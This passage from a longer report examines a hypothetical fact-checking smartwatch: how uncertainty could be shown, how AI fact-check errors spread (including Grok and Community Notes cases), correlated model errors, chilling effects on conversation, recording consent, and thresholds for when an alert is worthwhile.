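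If a watch buzzes only for false claims, the buzz itself is a verdict, even if the text gives only evidence. To show evidence without a verdict, the watch would also have to buzz for some true claims, which would interrupt people more often.

### Showing uncertainty

A confidence figure would fit easily on a watch but seems to do little good. Warren and colleagues found that people who read explanations of why the AI was unsure followed wrong verdicts about as often as people who didn't. The figure itself did affect people, who accepted 63% of high-confidence verdicts and 47% of low-confidence ones. But Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that both kinds of verdict were wrong equally often, so the figure was no guide to accuracy. Jain and colleagues used a confidence score that matched accuracy fairly well, and people still deferred too much when they saw it beside the verdict.

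It may be better for the system to stay silent when its confidence is low. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise took the majority view of several people. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for the majority alone. Its accuracy rose to 91.3% when the people could see the AI's evidence.

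Having the watch stay silent on its least certain verdicts suits conversation better than the other remedies because it requires no effort from the wearer. It does depend on a trustworthy confidence score. Jain and colleagues measured confidence by running their model 50 times on each sentence and counting how often it gave the same answer. Doing this for everything a person hears in a day would take a lot of computing, but a watch could limit it to claims it was about to flag.

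### Judging first, and asking someone else

Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice can reduce over-deference, according to earlier work that Jain and colleagues cite. In Berger and colleagues' results, people who had formed their own view kept most of their correct answers but also turned down most of the AI's good advice. In conversation, the alert usually comes before people can commit to an answer, so this approach is better suited to a summary afterwards.

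Berger and colleagues propose having the person and the AI decide independently. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. In simulations using existing data, this method beat giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

When the AI was wrong, the method did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. The tiebreaker would be right in about 21 of the 34 disagreements in the table, the same as someone who always sided with the AI. The method also worked badly when people did little better than guessing, as when they tried to spot fake hotel reviews.

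Someone with a nut allergy who doubts an alert from their watch could often ask another guest whether the chocolate contains nuts, without mentioning the alert. This takes a few seconds and works for things that people commonly know or can read on the wrapper. But the guest may have heard the remark that triggered the alert, and friends often share the same misconceptions. If the guest is wearing the same brand of watch, their answer may only repeat the same alert.

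## How do its mistakes spread?

A wrong verdict can outlast the conversation it came from. The listener may go on half believing it after a retraction, repeat it to other people and keep it in a transcript or summary. It may also end up on web pages that later checks rely on. The best-documented cases come from social media, so much of this is inference when applied to conversation.

Suppose two sisters are discussing their grandmother's medicine. One correctly warns that it shouldn't be taken with grapefruit juice, and the other's watch buzzes with "False: grapefruit is safe with this medicine".

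### In the listener's memory

Because the warning was true, the alert is misinformation that looks like a correction. If the maker later retracts the alert, the retraction is a correction, so the continued influence effect should apply. To use invented numbers, the wearer's belief in the warning might fall from 80 out of 100 to 50 after the alert and recover only to 70 after the retraction. The retraction would probably arrive hours or days late, and corrections tend to work less well after a delay.

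An online experiment from April 2017 tested the first half of this argument. The 434 participants, all American adults, watched a four-minute video of speeches in Congress and then read a news article about them. Some read an entirely accurate article but then saw a warning that some of its information was wrong. Afterwards, everyone took a memory test on the video.

People who read only a vague article recognised 59% of the details. Those who read an accurate article recognised 72% to 76%, but only 68% to 70% if they also got the false warning. On nine of the 20 questions, the accurate article raised recognition by about 17 points, and the false warning removed about eight of them, or about half the gain. On the other eleven, the warning's effect was smaller and could be due to chance. The warning also made people rate the article as less credible. Psychologists call this the tainted truth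 effect.

The experiment shows that a false warning can make people discard accurate information, at least for a few minutes. The warning covered a whole article, while a watch would flag one remark. The experiment doesn't show how much damage survives a retraction, because the participants took the test without learning that the warning was false. The nearest estimate comes from Blank and Launay, who pooled 25 studies in which people were misinformed about something they had witnessed and then warned about the misinformation. The warnings removed about half of its effect on memory.

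### In what people tell each other

The sister with the watch may tell her grandmother's carer that grapefruit is fine, without mentioning where she got the idea. A retraction sent to her watch won't reach the carer unless she passes it on.

In October 2025, an AI system that writes Community Notes on X drafted a note wrongly dating MSNBC's aerial footage of a large Boston protest against Donald Trump to 2017. X's raters never approved the draft, but screenshots of it spread and became the basis for a post by Senator Ted Cruz, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). PolitiFact confirmed that the footage was real, partly because four Boston-area television stations had shown similar views that day. Cruz's post later disappeared and the AI note writer acknowledged its mistake, but nobody could update the screenshots.

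Most AI verdicts don't spread nearly this far. Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply had 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts. The Boston note probably spread because it suited people who wanted the crowd to look smaller. Likewise, the person most likely to repeat a false alarm in a conversation is someone it helps to win an argument.

### When everyone relies on the same AI

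Mistakes often stop spreading because somebody else knows better, but that only works if people make different mistakes. Suppose five friends judge a claim independently and each is right 80% of the time. The chance that at least three of them are right is:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94

If all five defer to one AI that is right 90% of the time, each friend is right more often than before, but the group's accuracy falls to 90% because nobody disagrees when the AI is wrong. The table shows what happens in between, assuming the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the friends' own.

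| Friends who defer to the AI | The majority is right | All five are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 0.03% |
| One | 95.7% | 0.02% |
| Two | 94.4% | 0.08% |
| Three | 90% | 0.4% |
| Four | 90% | 2% |
| Five | 90% | 10% |

In a group of five friends who decide by majority vote, one friend who defers to the AI improves the group's judgement. If three defer to it, their votes decide the outcome, even when the AI is wrong.

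The example is unfavorable to the AI in two ways. Real friends share misconceptions, so a majority of five would probably be right less than 94% of the time. And a group that always deferred to an AI with 98% accuracy, which GPT-5.4 achieved on Yang's clear-cut claims, would be right more often than a majority of independent friends. But that group would be unanimously wrong 2% of the time, compared with 0.03% for independent friends.

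Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using different AIs is not an easy remedy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

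Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items that asked, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts that into a number of independent votes:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. On the same measure of independence, people scored between 4.0 and 5.8 across three datasets, but the correct answer was defined as whatever most of 100 people had chosen, which probably favours people.

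Adding many more models doesn't eliminate the mistakes they share. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17 (5.2%). No method of voting on or choosing among those models' answers could have scored above 94.8%.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) is the closest of these tests to fact-checking. Pairs drawn from 15 openly available models judged the same claims. On average, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims. Reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their answers reduced this to 9.1% because it was more accurate, but it didn't make the models' errors any more independent.

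Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one way of reading that activity, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, shared mistakes rose slightly. The arithmetic explains why the benefit is so small. If two models each wrongly accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of r, the share that both accept is:

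p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If each model is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong together 4.2% of the time when the correlation between their errors is 0.36, and 3.3% when it is 0.26. Halving each model's error rate to 5% would help more than lowering the correlation, cutting shared errors to 2.0% even at a correlation of 0.36.

These shared errors are missed falsehoods, and shared false alarms may be more or less common. The models are also weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. Still, if the sisters' cousin wears another brand of watch and it shows the same verdict on grapefruit, the match is weaker confirmation than it seems. The two watches may even use the same model.

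### In written records

The sister's evening summary might list the grapefruit alert among the day's corrections. A reminder a week later would then reinforce the mistake just as it would an accurate correction. If she later asked an AI assistant about her grandmother's diet, it might find the alert in her saved transcripts and present it as something the family had already checked.

Someone also has to keep correcting such records. Grok writes an online reference site where readers can suggest edits, and at first a typical suggestion was decided within about three minutes. According to Lawfare, decisions almost stopped around 24 April 2026, leaving 13,002 suggestions undecided. Some of the earlier edits were spam or attempts to slant an entry, so not every unanswered suggestion is a missed correction, but readers can't tell from the page which ones are.

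### In the sources that later checks use

Full Fact's audit showed that chatbots can repeat a falsehood after a fact-check is online, and accurate sources can also mislead them. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts from the first days of the war in June 2025. Users tagged Grok 353 times about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv.

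Grok's 312 answers varied widely, sometimes within the same minute. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of them confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Some cited a real missile attack on the airport the month before. Grok also accepted a fake video of collapsing buildings as real, drawing on accurate reports about the war from outlets such as CNN and CBS News that didn't address whether the video was real.

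The Community Note improved Grok's answers. Grok began citing it within about a minute of the note's first known appearance and used it 67 times to reject the airport video, though a few later answers still treated the footage as real.

In the Boston case, the same reliance on notes spread a mistake. Grok repeatedly dated the protest footage to 2017, and BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, traced this to the unapproved draft note. The draft linked to three pages about protests in 2017, but none of the pages supported its claim. People then shared screenshots of both the draft and Grok's answers, so the mistake appeared to have two sources. Grok eventually corrected itself and began citing BBC Verify.

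This kind of circular sourcing is less likely for most everyday mistakes, because one sister's post about grapefruit on a family forum would have to compete with medical websites. A shorter loop could form if the company that makes the watch stored past verdicts to save time. One wrong verdict could then reach every customer who heard the same claim.

### Fewer people checking

Volunteers supplied the evidence that improved Grok's answers about the airport video, and journalists supplied it for the Boston footage. AI checking could undermine itself if it led such people to stop doing this work.

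Activity on X's Community Notes fell around the time Grok became available in the site's public threads, in March 2025. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou extended the trend from the three months before the launch to estimate what would have happened without it. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, reports that they found significant declines in notes, contributors, ratings and requests for notes over the next three months. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial fall in proposed notes. They suspect that AI is replacing the notes, but say their data don't show cause and effect.

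The decline may have other explanations. According to NBC News, it began in February, before the launch and in the same month that Elon Musk claimed without evidence that governments were gaming the system. X attributed it to natural swings in world events, since 2024 had been full of elections. That could also account for much of the 26% drop in notes that Indicator found between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. Zhou and Hou's estimate is vulnerable to the same problem, because three winter months after a US presidential election are a poor guide to an ordinary spring.

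Bobek and colleagues found no sign that Grok replaces notes on individual posts. Posts that attracted more questions to Grok were neither more nor less likely to receive a helpful note. Their comparison would not detect volunteers losing interest in the whole programme, though. Wack and Warren found that 84.4% of 29,294 posts people asked Grok about in early 2026 had received no note of any kind, so there was no note for Grok to replace. Only 968 of the posts, about one in thirty, displayed a note.

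AI now also writes many of the notes. Eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes that the public saw each day in autumn 2025, according to CJR, and eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* reports that most displayed AI notes are on posts for which no human had proposed one, so much of this is additional coverage. But volunteers still have to rate the notes, and well over three-quarters of those written in the programme's first two months with AI writers had no rating when CJR checked.

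Losing human checkers would matter because they flag different posts than AI checkers do. Glauser reports that Grok and Perplexity rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had marked as misleading. The Community Notes volunteers may have been wrong about some of these posts, but if only AI checkers were left, nobody would notice the disagreement.

The evidence on displacement is therefore suggestive at best, and it concerns volunteers on one website. No one knows whether people with a fact-checking watch would stop looking things up or asking each other.

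### Limiting the spread

The maker of a watch can't retract a mistake without knowing who received it. A log could record each alert with the claim, the verdict, the sources and the model version. If a source later changed or a customer reported an error, the maker could find every alert that relied on the same evidence.

The retraction should then go to everyone who received the alert. It needs to name the original claim and explain the mistake, for the same reasons that other corrections do: "Our alert about grapefruit was wrong. Grapefruit juice can interact with this medicine." The maker should also remove the alert from summaries and cancel any reminder about it. A version the wearer could forward would help reach people like the carer, whom the maker cannot contact.

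Better use of sources might have prevented the Boston mistake. Software could exclude unapproved notes and count pages that copy one another as a single source. For the grandmother's medicine, it could contradict someone only when the official patient leaflet supports the correction, since ten forum posts may all repeat one person's mistake.

A second model is worth adding only if it is accurate and tests show that it makes mistakes on different claims than the first. A different brand name is poor evidence of that. Some claims should go to a person. Glauser quotes Cameron Martel suggesting that AI systems refer breaking news, and claims they can't easily verify, to human fact-checkers. No fact-checker would be on call for a family conversation, but the watch could display "Not settled: ask a pharmacist".

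To retract the grapefruit alert, the maker would need to log at least a summary of what the other sister said, and she may never have agreed to that.

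## Would people speak less freely?

The sister who correctly warned about grapefruit may keep her next warning to herself if she learns that a watch contradicted her and kept a record of it. That would be a chilling effect, in which people withhold lawful or useful speech for fear of being watched, flagged or recorded. The watch might also deter people from saying things they suspect are false and change how they treat its wearer. No published study seems to have measured any of these effects in conversations monitored by an always-on fact-checker. In the closest evidence, politicians made fewer false statements after a fact-check but also said less overall, and readers seemed to avoid sensitive topics after learning that a government might be watching.

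The closest test in live conversation is *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026), which studied a software agent that joins Zoom meetings. The agent received a document beforehand and spoke up when somebody misstated a fact from it and nobody corrected the mistake within a few turns. In sessions with 23 participants, 163 of its 164 interventions gave correct or partly correct information. People still made mistakes of their own with the agent listening, but that doesn't show whether they made fewer than usual or held back more. The paper's main findings concern accuracy, timing and what participants preferred.

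### Do people make fewer false claims?

The best evidence for deterrence comes from politicians, who speak in public and have careers to protect. For *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) ran an experiment with 1,169 state legislators in nine US states during the 2012 election campaign. They sent one randomly chosen group three letters warning that fact-checkers were active in the state and that being caught in a false statement could damage a politician's reputation and chances of re-election. A second group got letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, and the rest got no letters.

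By election day, PolitiFact or the press had questioned the accuracy of 1.3% of the legislators who received the warning, compared with 2.8% of the others. The relative drop is large but based on very few people. Five warned legislators faced such criticism, compared with about 11 expected if the letters had made no difference. The result is statistically significant only in a test that assumes the letters could not have made things worse.

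The warned legislators appeared in the news as often as the others and published as much on their websites, so they don't seem to have spoken less. Nyhan and Reifler raise the possibility that the legislators made fewer specific factual claims, leaving fact-checkers less to criticise, but did not test it. Reason's *Does Correcting Politicians Make Them More Truthful?* adds that the letters were only a threat, and that politicians who are actually corrected in public might refuse to back down.

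An Italian experiment addressed both points. In *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) followed 55 members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, they randomly picked one member who had made a false statement the week before. Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking organisation, then published a fact-check of one of that politician's false statements and tagged the politician on Twitter.

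The ten politicians had averaged 0.67 false statements a week. After the fact-check they made about 0.38 fewer than expected, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. Some decline was likely anyway, since the researchers picked people who had just said something false. But politicians who were eligible in the same week and not picked had a drop less than half as large. None of the ten seems to have responded with defiance, at least in this small group.

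The number of correct statements barely changed, but the total number of statements fell by about 6.5 a week, from 52, though this estimate is only marginally significant. Unverifiable statements made up a larger share of what remained, and Mattozzi and colleagues suggest that politicians were using vaguer language to escape scrutiny. The shift looks slight, though, because the paper's averages imply that about 97% of the statements were unverifiable to begin with and that the number of unverifiable statements fell too. Politicians seem to have responded more by saying less than by speaking more vaguely.

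The fact-checked politicians' colleagues in the same party or on the same committee did not noticeably change their behavior, even though the researchers advertised each fact-check around the Italian parliament. If the same happens at a dinner table, a guest whom the watch corrects might become more careful for a while, and the others might carry on as before.

Politicians also say false things for different reasons than dinner guests do. Mattozzi and colleagues doubt that the politicians were only learning from honest mistakes, because those whom Pagella Politica had criticised in the previous year reacted at least as strongly as the rest. Among friends, most false claims are presumably honest mistakes. People who don't know they are wrong have no reason to hold back, so deterrence would mainly affect exaggeration, bluffing and sales talk.

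### Do people keep quiet about true things?

Most research on chilling effects concerns governments and the internet. In June 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting people's online communications. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined how these reports affected readers of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack".

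Monthly views of these articles had been rising slowly, but they fell by just under 25% immediately after the revelations and then kept declining. These figures leave out the article on Hamas, whose readership rose sharply during two wars in Gaza. With that article included, the immediate drop was over 30%, but the later decline disappeared.

Views of all English Wikipedia articles also fell that month, by about 15%, so roughly ten percentage points of the drop in views of the terrorism articles were specific to those articles. Penney found no significant drop in views of comparison articles on infrastructure, such as "bridge". Views of articles on domestic security agencies fell by 19% in one analysis, but that drop was not statistically significant and shrank to 7% after a further statistical correction.

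Penney's study was observational, and the revelations reached everyone at once, so he had no true control group. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that the study counted only views from desktop computers, at a time when readers were gradually switching to phones. That gradual shift can't easily explain a sudden drop in one month, but it may have contributed to the later decline.

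Some legal scholars are unconvinced by this kind of evidence. Penney describes their objections in Princeton CITP's *(Mis)conceptions About the Impact of Surveillance*. Leslie Kendrick called the evidence "flimsy", and Eric Posner argued that political debate had been unusually robust while surveillance was expanding. Sklansky noted that people share huge amounts of personal information online and that workers still send emails their employers can read. Penney replied that the critics expect effects as dramatic as those in George Orwell's *1984* and so overlook subtler ones. Both sides could be right, since a country can have lively political debate while some people avoid reading about dirty bombs.

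Reading an encyclopedia is also private, whereas a chill on conversation affects what people say to others. Elizabeth Stoycheff came closer to studying that by showing 255 people a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes in Iraq. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, most participants supported or at least tolerated government surveillance. Under surveillance, these people spoke out more if they thought they were in the majority and less if they thought they were in the minority.

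A fact-checker assesses claims, not opinions, but someone with an unpopular view might expect it to favor the majority. Its warnings would also single out one person for one remark. In Penney's later survey about hypothetical situations, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, government surveillance and legal notices addressed to the person consistently had the greatest chilling effect, though an alert on a friend's watch is much milder than a legal notice.

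### What people say about recorded talk

Meeting recorders and other listening devices are closer to an always-on fact-checker, but most of the evidence about them is self-reported. *I, Robot?* (2025) is based on a diary a researcher kept while using an AI speech aid that stored what they said. Over the first two weeks, the researcher increasingly avoided words and tones that would have been normal in conversation, and once went back to an ordinary notes app to complain to a friend about a neighbour, to avoid leaving a record. This is one person's experience, but it shows that people can move a conversation off the device without becoming any more accurate.

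Most of the 41 people surveyed for *AutoMeet* (2025), a test of automated meeting minutes in car engineering, said they would let software record their meetings if it deleted the recordings afterwards. When asked about drawbacks, 12 people mentioned confidential data, four said that recording inhibits open discussion and creative ideas, and four objected that it preserves statements nobody meant to be final. A fact-checker would go further than a recorder by also judging those half-formed statements.

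In a survey by Fellow, which sells an AI notetaker, 84% of users said they change how they speak when one is present. The summary in Fellow's *The State of AI Meeting Notetakers 2025* doesn't show that they say less, and some may just speak more clearly. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026), a study of AI recording in children's emergency care, cites a meta-analysis in which people reported changing their behaviour in front of a video camera, though less than in front of a human observer.

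People can reasonably be careful about what they say around an AI that records them. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes a US case in which an AI notetaker recorded and circulated allegedly discriminatory remarks that people made after a participant had left. The recording may have exposed real wrongdoing, but people who hear about such cases may also become wary of saying harmless things.

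### Which speakers have most reason to keep quiet?

A simple model, invented for illustration, shows whom a fact-checker would affect most. Suppose a speaker is right about a claim with probability q. The system flags true claims at its false-positive rate, which is 100% minus its specificity, and it flags false claims at its sensitivity. The chance that it flags the speaker is:

q × false-positive rate + (1 − q) × sensitivity

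The table assumes a sensitivity of 80%.

| How sure the speaker is | Chance of a flag at a 5% false-positive rate | Chance of a flag at a 25% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6% | 26% |
| 90% | 13% | 31% |
| 70% | 28% | 42% |
| 50% | 43% | 53% |

With the better checker, a speaker who is 70% sure is almost five times as likely to be flagged as one who is 99% sure, so tentative speech is affected first. This is mainly because less certain speakers are wrong more often. Even a system that never flagged a true claim would flag the 70% speaker 24% of the time. Making the checker more accurate can't remove this effect, since speakers don't know in advance which of their claims are wrong.

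False alarms matter much more to people who know their subject. At a 25% false-positive rate, someone who is 99% sure would be flagged about a quarter of the time, almost always wrongly. A pharmacist talking about medicines would have almost as much reason to keep quiet as someone repeating a rumour.

Whether people keep quiet depends on how much a flag bothers them. Suppose the embarrassment or annoyance of a flag is five times as great as the value a speaker gets from making the remark. They will speak only if the chance of a flag is below 20%. With the better checker, everyone who is less than 80% sure stays silent. With the worse one, everyone stays silent, because even a speaker who is certain and right has a 25% chance of being flagged.

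Listeners also lose useful information when people speak less freely. If people withhold 100 remarks that they are 70% sure of, the group avoids 30 false claims and misses 70 true ones. One of the 70 might be a half-remembered warning that grandmother shouldn't have grapefruit with her medicine, which someone could have checked with a pharmacist the same day.

The model assumes that people correctly judge how likely they are to be right and have some idea how often the checker is wrong. Someone who is confidently mistaken expects no flag, so the device doesn't deter them. The model also treats "I think it might react with grapefruit" the same as a flat assertion. A system that ignored hedged remarks wouldn't flag tentative speakers, but people could then avoid every flag by starting their sentences with "I think".

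### How would people treat whoever brought it?

Others at the table may hold the wearer responsible for what the device does. Online comments about AI devices that record daily life suggest why some of Gupta and colleagues' participants thought Fact-Nudger impolite among friends. According to *Black Mirror?* (2026), some commenters imagined using such devices as witnesses against partners, friends or colleagues who deny what they said. One looked forward to "the amount of arguments I could win". Another described the device as "basically wearing a spy on your body". Both were reacting to the idea of such a device rather than to experience with one, but their comments show that the same recording can look like protection to the wearer and a threat to everyone else.

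A machine's verdict can also make people more willing to accuse each other. In *Lie Detection Algorithms Disrupt the Social Dynamics of Accusation Behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues gave people access to an algorithm that detected lies better than humans do. Without it, participants were reluctant to accuse anyone. Only a minority of those offered the algorithm asked for its prediction, but those who asked consistently relied on it when deciding whether to accuse. They were also more willing to act on a prediction of lying than people who received one without asking.

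People who buy a fact-checking watch would resemble that minority, since they have chosen to receive its alerts, but their friends have not made that choice. A wearer who is already suspicious may take an alert as proof that a friend lied, when it only marks a claim as false, and about half of the alerts in ordinary conversation could be wrong.

Being corrected in public can worsen what people share next. In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) replied to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news, giving each a link to a fact-check. Afterwards, these users retweeted news that was more partisan and came from lower-quality sources, and the language in their retweets was more toxic. The tweets they wrote themselves did not change significantly. One possible explanation is that a public correction turns people's attention from accuracy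 to how they look to others.

The Italian politicians, by contrast, made fewer false statements after a public fact-check. They had reputations at stake and a well-known organisation was checking them, while the Twitter users were hearing from a stranger about a single post. A friend corrected over dinner fits neither case well, because they care what the others at the table think, as the politicians care what voters think, but may also feel personally slighted.

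Closeness may make people more guarded. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) studied people who share a chatbot account and can see one another's questions. Some avoided certain topics or deleted their chats, and some were more self-conscious with close friends or siblings than with strangers. Power also matters. *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025) studied AI agents that give feedback on who is talking too much in meetings. One participant warned that a hostile boss could use the feedback against people, and another expected that if everyone saw it, "everyone will just speak less". A record of an employee's factual mistakes would be more damaging than a record of their speaking time.

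### Consent to recording

In many places, the wearer can't legally record a conversation without the others' consent. The US federal Wiretap Act generally allows people to record conversations they take part in, but some states are stricter. California's Penal Code requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. Germany's Criminal Code makes it an offence to record someone's private speech without authority. Deleting the audio after transcribing it does not automatically exempt a system. The Ethics Centre's *should your ai notetaker be in the room* notes that, depending on location, even a temporary recording may require lasting proof of consent.

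Getting that agreement is harder at a family lunch than in a scheduled meeting. People arrive late, children join in, and a waiter may make a checkable claim about whether a dessert contains nuts. The device may also be hard to notice. Barry reports in *When AI Attends Every Meeting, What Effect Does it Have?* that the workplace assistant Slackbot can now listen through a computer's audio feed without joining the call as a visible participant.

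*REMORA* (2026) describes a voice assistant that helps people remember conversations. Its designers require a visible recording signal, records that people can review, and reliable deletion, because the assistant stores information that partly belongs to people other than the user. Participants raised privacy before any other concern.

A visible signal is fairer to the speaker, but it also keeps reminding people that the device is listening. Hiding the signal might let people speak more freely until somebody found out, and after that they might wonder whether every watch in the room was listening. Asking for consent is therefore worth the loss of some spontaneity, although a guest who is the only one with an objection may agree just to avoid a scene.

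### Would people get used to it, or welcome it?

The most common reply to these worries is that people adapt, and the evidence for this is mixed. After the Snowden revelations, Google searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5%, according to earlier research that Penney cites, and Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that the dip faded within a few months. But the Wikipedia articles Penney studied were still losing readers a year later, and the self-censorship recorded in the speech-aid diary increased over the first two weeks. None of this settles how a group of friends would respond to a watch that occasionally contradicts them.

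People not reporting a chilling effect is also weak evidence that there isn't one. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* discusses Muslim Americans who reported no change in their behaviour after the surveillance revelations. They might already have been used to such treatment, or a chilling effect might have made them reluctant to report it.

If people did forget about the device, they would speak more freely but have less reason to be careful about what they say. Ideally, they would stop worrying about false alarms but still check doubtful claims before repeating them. That requires a device that rarely flags true statements, because each false alarm reminds careful speakers that the device is listening and gives them a reason to distrust it.

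Some people might speak more. *When AI is Listening, Women Speak More*, in The Persistent, reports that Read AI analysed 159,870 virtual and hybrid meetings and found that women contributed about 9% more than men when an AI notetaker was present. Other studies have found that women speak 25% less than men in meetings. Read AI and the researchers suspect that people who know they are being recorded watch what they say more, which may leave others more room to talk. Read AI sells a notetaker, and the companies that use one may differ from those in the other studies, so the notetaker may not be the cause. But a fact-checker could plausibly have a similar effect, since someone who is often talked over by a confident colleague might welcome a device that backs them up when they are right.

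People can also adapt in less useful ways. Barry reports that workers are learning to game AI transcripts by appearing to participate without really being involved. People around a fact-checker could likewise learn to say things that are easy to verify, such as dates and prices, and save their doubts and guesses for when the watch is off.

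## When should it speak, and to whom?

A fact-checker should alert people only when a claim is likely enough to be false to justify the risk of a wrong alert. If a wrong alert does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the claim has to be at least 80% likely to be false. The threshold changes with the stakes, and it works only if the system's confidence matches its accuracy. How the system delivers a correction also matters. In the closest live test, twice as many people wanted a correcting agent to raise its hand first as wanted it to speak right away.

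### The threshold for an alert

Suppose that correcting a false claim is worth B to the listener, and that wrongly contradicting a true one costs C. If the probability that the claim is false is p, an alert is worth on average:

p × B − (1 − p) × C

Silence is worth zero in this calculation, so the system should speak when the result is above zero. That happens when:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If C is four times B, the threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. At that threshold, four of every five alerts are right and gain 4B in total, while the wrong one loses 4B, so the listener breaks even.

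Doctors face a similar choice when a patient might have a disease and the treatment carries risks. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives thresholds for that choice from the treatment's benefits and risks. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* considers when software should help without being asked, using a scheduling assistant called LookOut as an example.

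The rule needs a probability that can be trusted, and language models often report high confidence whether or not they are right. Suppose a system claims to be 90% sure of each alert but is right only 60% of the time. By its own figure, each alert gains 0.9B − 0.1 × 4B, or 0.5B. In fact, each one loses value:

0.6B − 0.4 × 4B = −B

Ten alerts would leave the listener worse off by 10B, and 100 alerts by 100B. A developer would have to measure how often the system is right when it reports 90% confidence, and use that figure to set the threshold.

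The same problem can occur even when the average is acceptable. Suppose a watch gives ten alerts, of which five are 95% likely to be right and five are 67% likely. The average is 81%, just above the threshold, and the ten alerts together gain the wearer 0.5B. But the confident alerts gain 3.75B and the doubtful ones lose 3.25B, so the wearer would do much better with only the confident ones.

### How the stakes change it

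Even a correct alert interrupts people. If each interruption costs K, the threshold rises to:

(C + K) ÷ (B + C)

The table applies this to four remarks. The values are invented, and the cost of one interruption is set at 1.

| Remark | Value of a right alert | Cost of a wrong alert | Alert if the remark is at least this likely to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are no nuts in this chocolate" | 100 | 5 | 6% |
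| "Don't have grapefruit with that medicine" | 5 | 100 | 96% |
| "The contract has a 60-day notice period" | 20 | 20 | 53% |
| "It rained every day of our honeymoon" | 1 | 10 | Never |

For someone with a nut allergy, a correct alert about the chocolate may prevent a serious reaction, while a mistaken one means they miss a dessert. The stakes are reversed for the grapefruit remark, since a correct alert lets the grandmother have her breakfast juice again but a mistaken one could harm her. A rule such as "be quicker to speak about health" would therefore be a mistake. The system needs to be quick to question reassurances and very slow to contradict warnings.

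The contract falls in between, because either mistake could cost money. The honeymoon story has a threshold of 100%, so no alert is worth giving. Nobody will act on what the weather was 20 years ago, and contradicting the storyteller spoils the story.

Another problem with a 6% threshold is that most alerts at that level would be wrong if they began with "False". An alert saying "Check the wrapper: many chocolate bars contain nuts" would be accurate whether or not that bar did. Doctors have a similar middle option when they can run a test before deciding whether to treat.

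Suppose the watch in the first example, where C is 4B, can also prompt the wearer to check a claim. Suppose too that the prompt does half as much good as a right verdict when the claim is false, and only 0.5B of harm when the claim is true. Leaving aside the harm of interrupting, the watch should stay silent if the claim is less than 50% likely to be false, ask the wearer to check if the likelihood is between 50% and 87.5%, and give a verdict above that.

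Who is speaking also matters, because it affects how likely a claim is to be false. One of Gupta and colleagues' participants wanted the watch for sales booths because they didn't trust salespeople, while another would not use it in a hospital because they trusted the doctors.

### Interruptions and ignored alerts

Nobody has measured how much an interruption by a fact-checker disrupts ordinary conversation. Participants in the Fact-Nudger experiment rated the mental workload of watching clips at 2.40 with the watch and 2.62 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But they didn't have to reply to anyone, and one still said the watch could be distracting.

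Frequent alerts may also stop working, because people who get too many warnings, especially false ones, begin to ignore them all (alarm fatigue). Gupta and colleagues cite earlier research on "label fatigue", in which repeated warning labels on social media lose their effect.

More recently, *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested live warnings about the risks of AI responses. In most of the recorded interactions, people carried on without explicitly responding to the warning. They may have ignored it, or read it and seen no need to react. Participants said they checked questionable or consequential claims more often, but direct scrutiny did not rise significantly.

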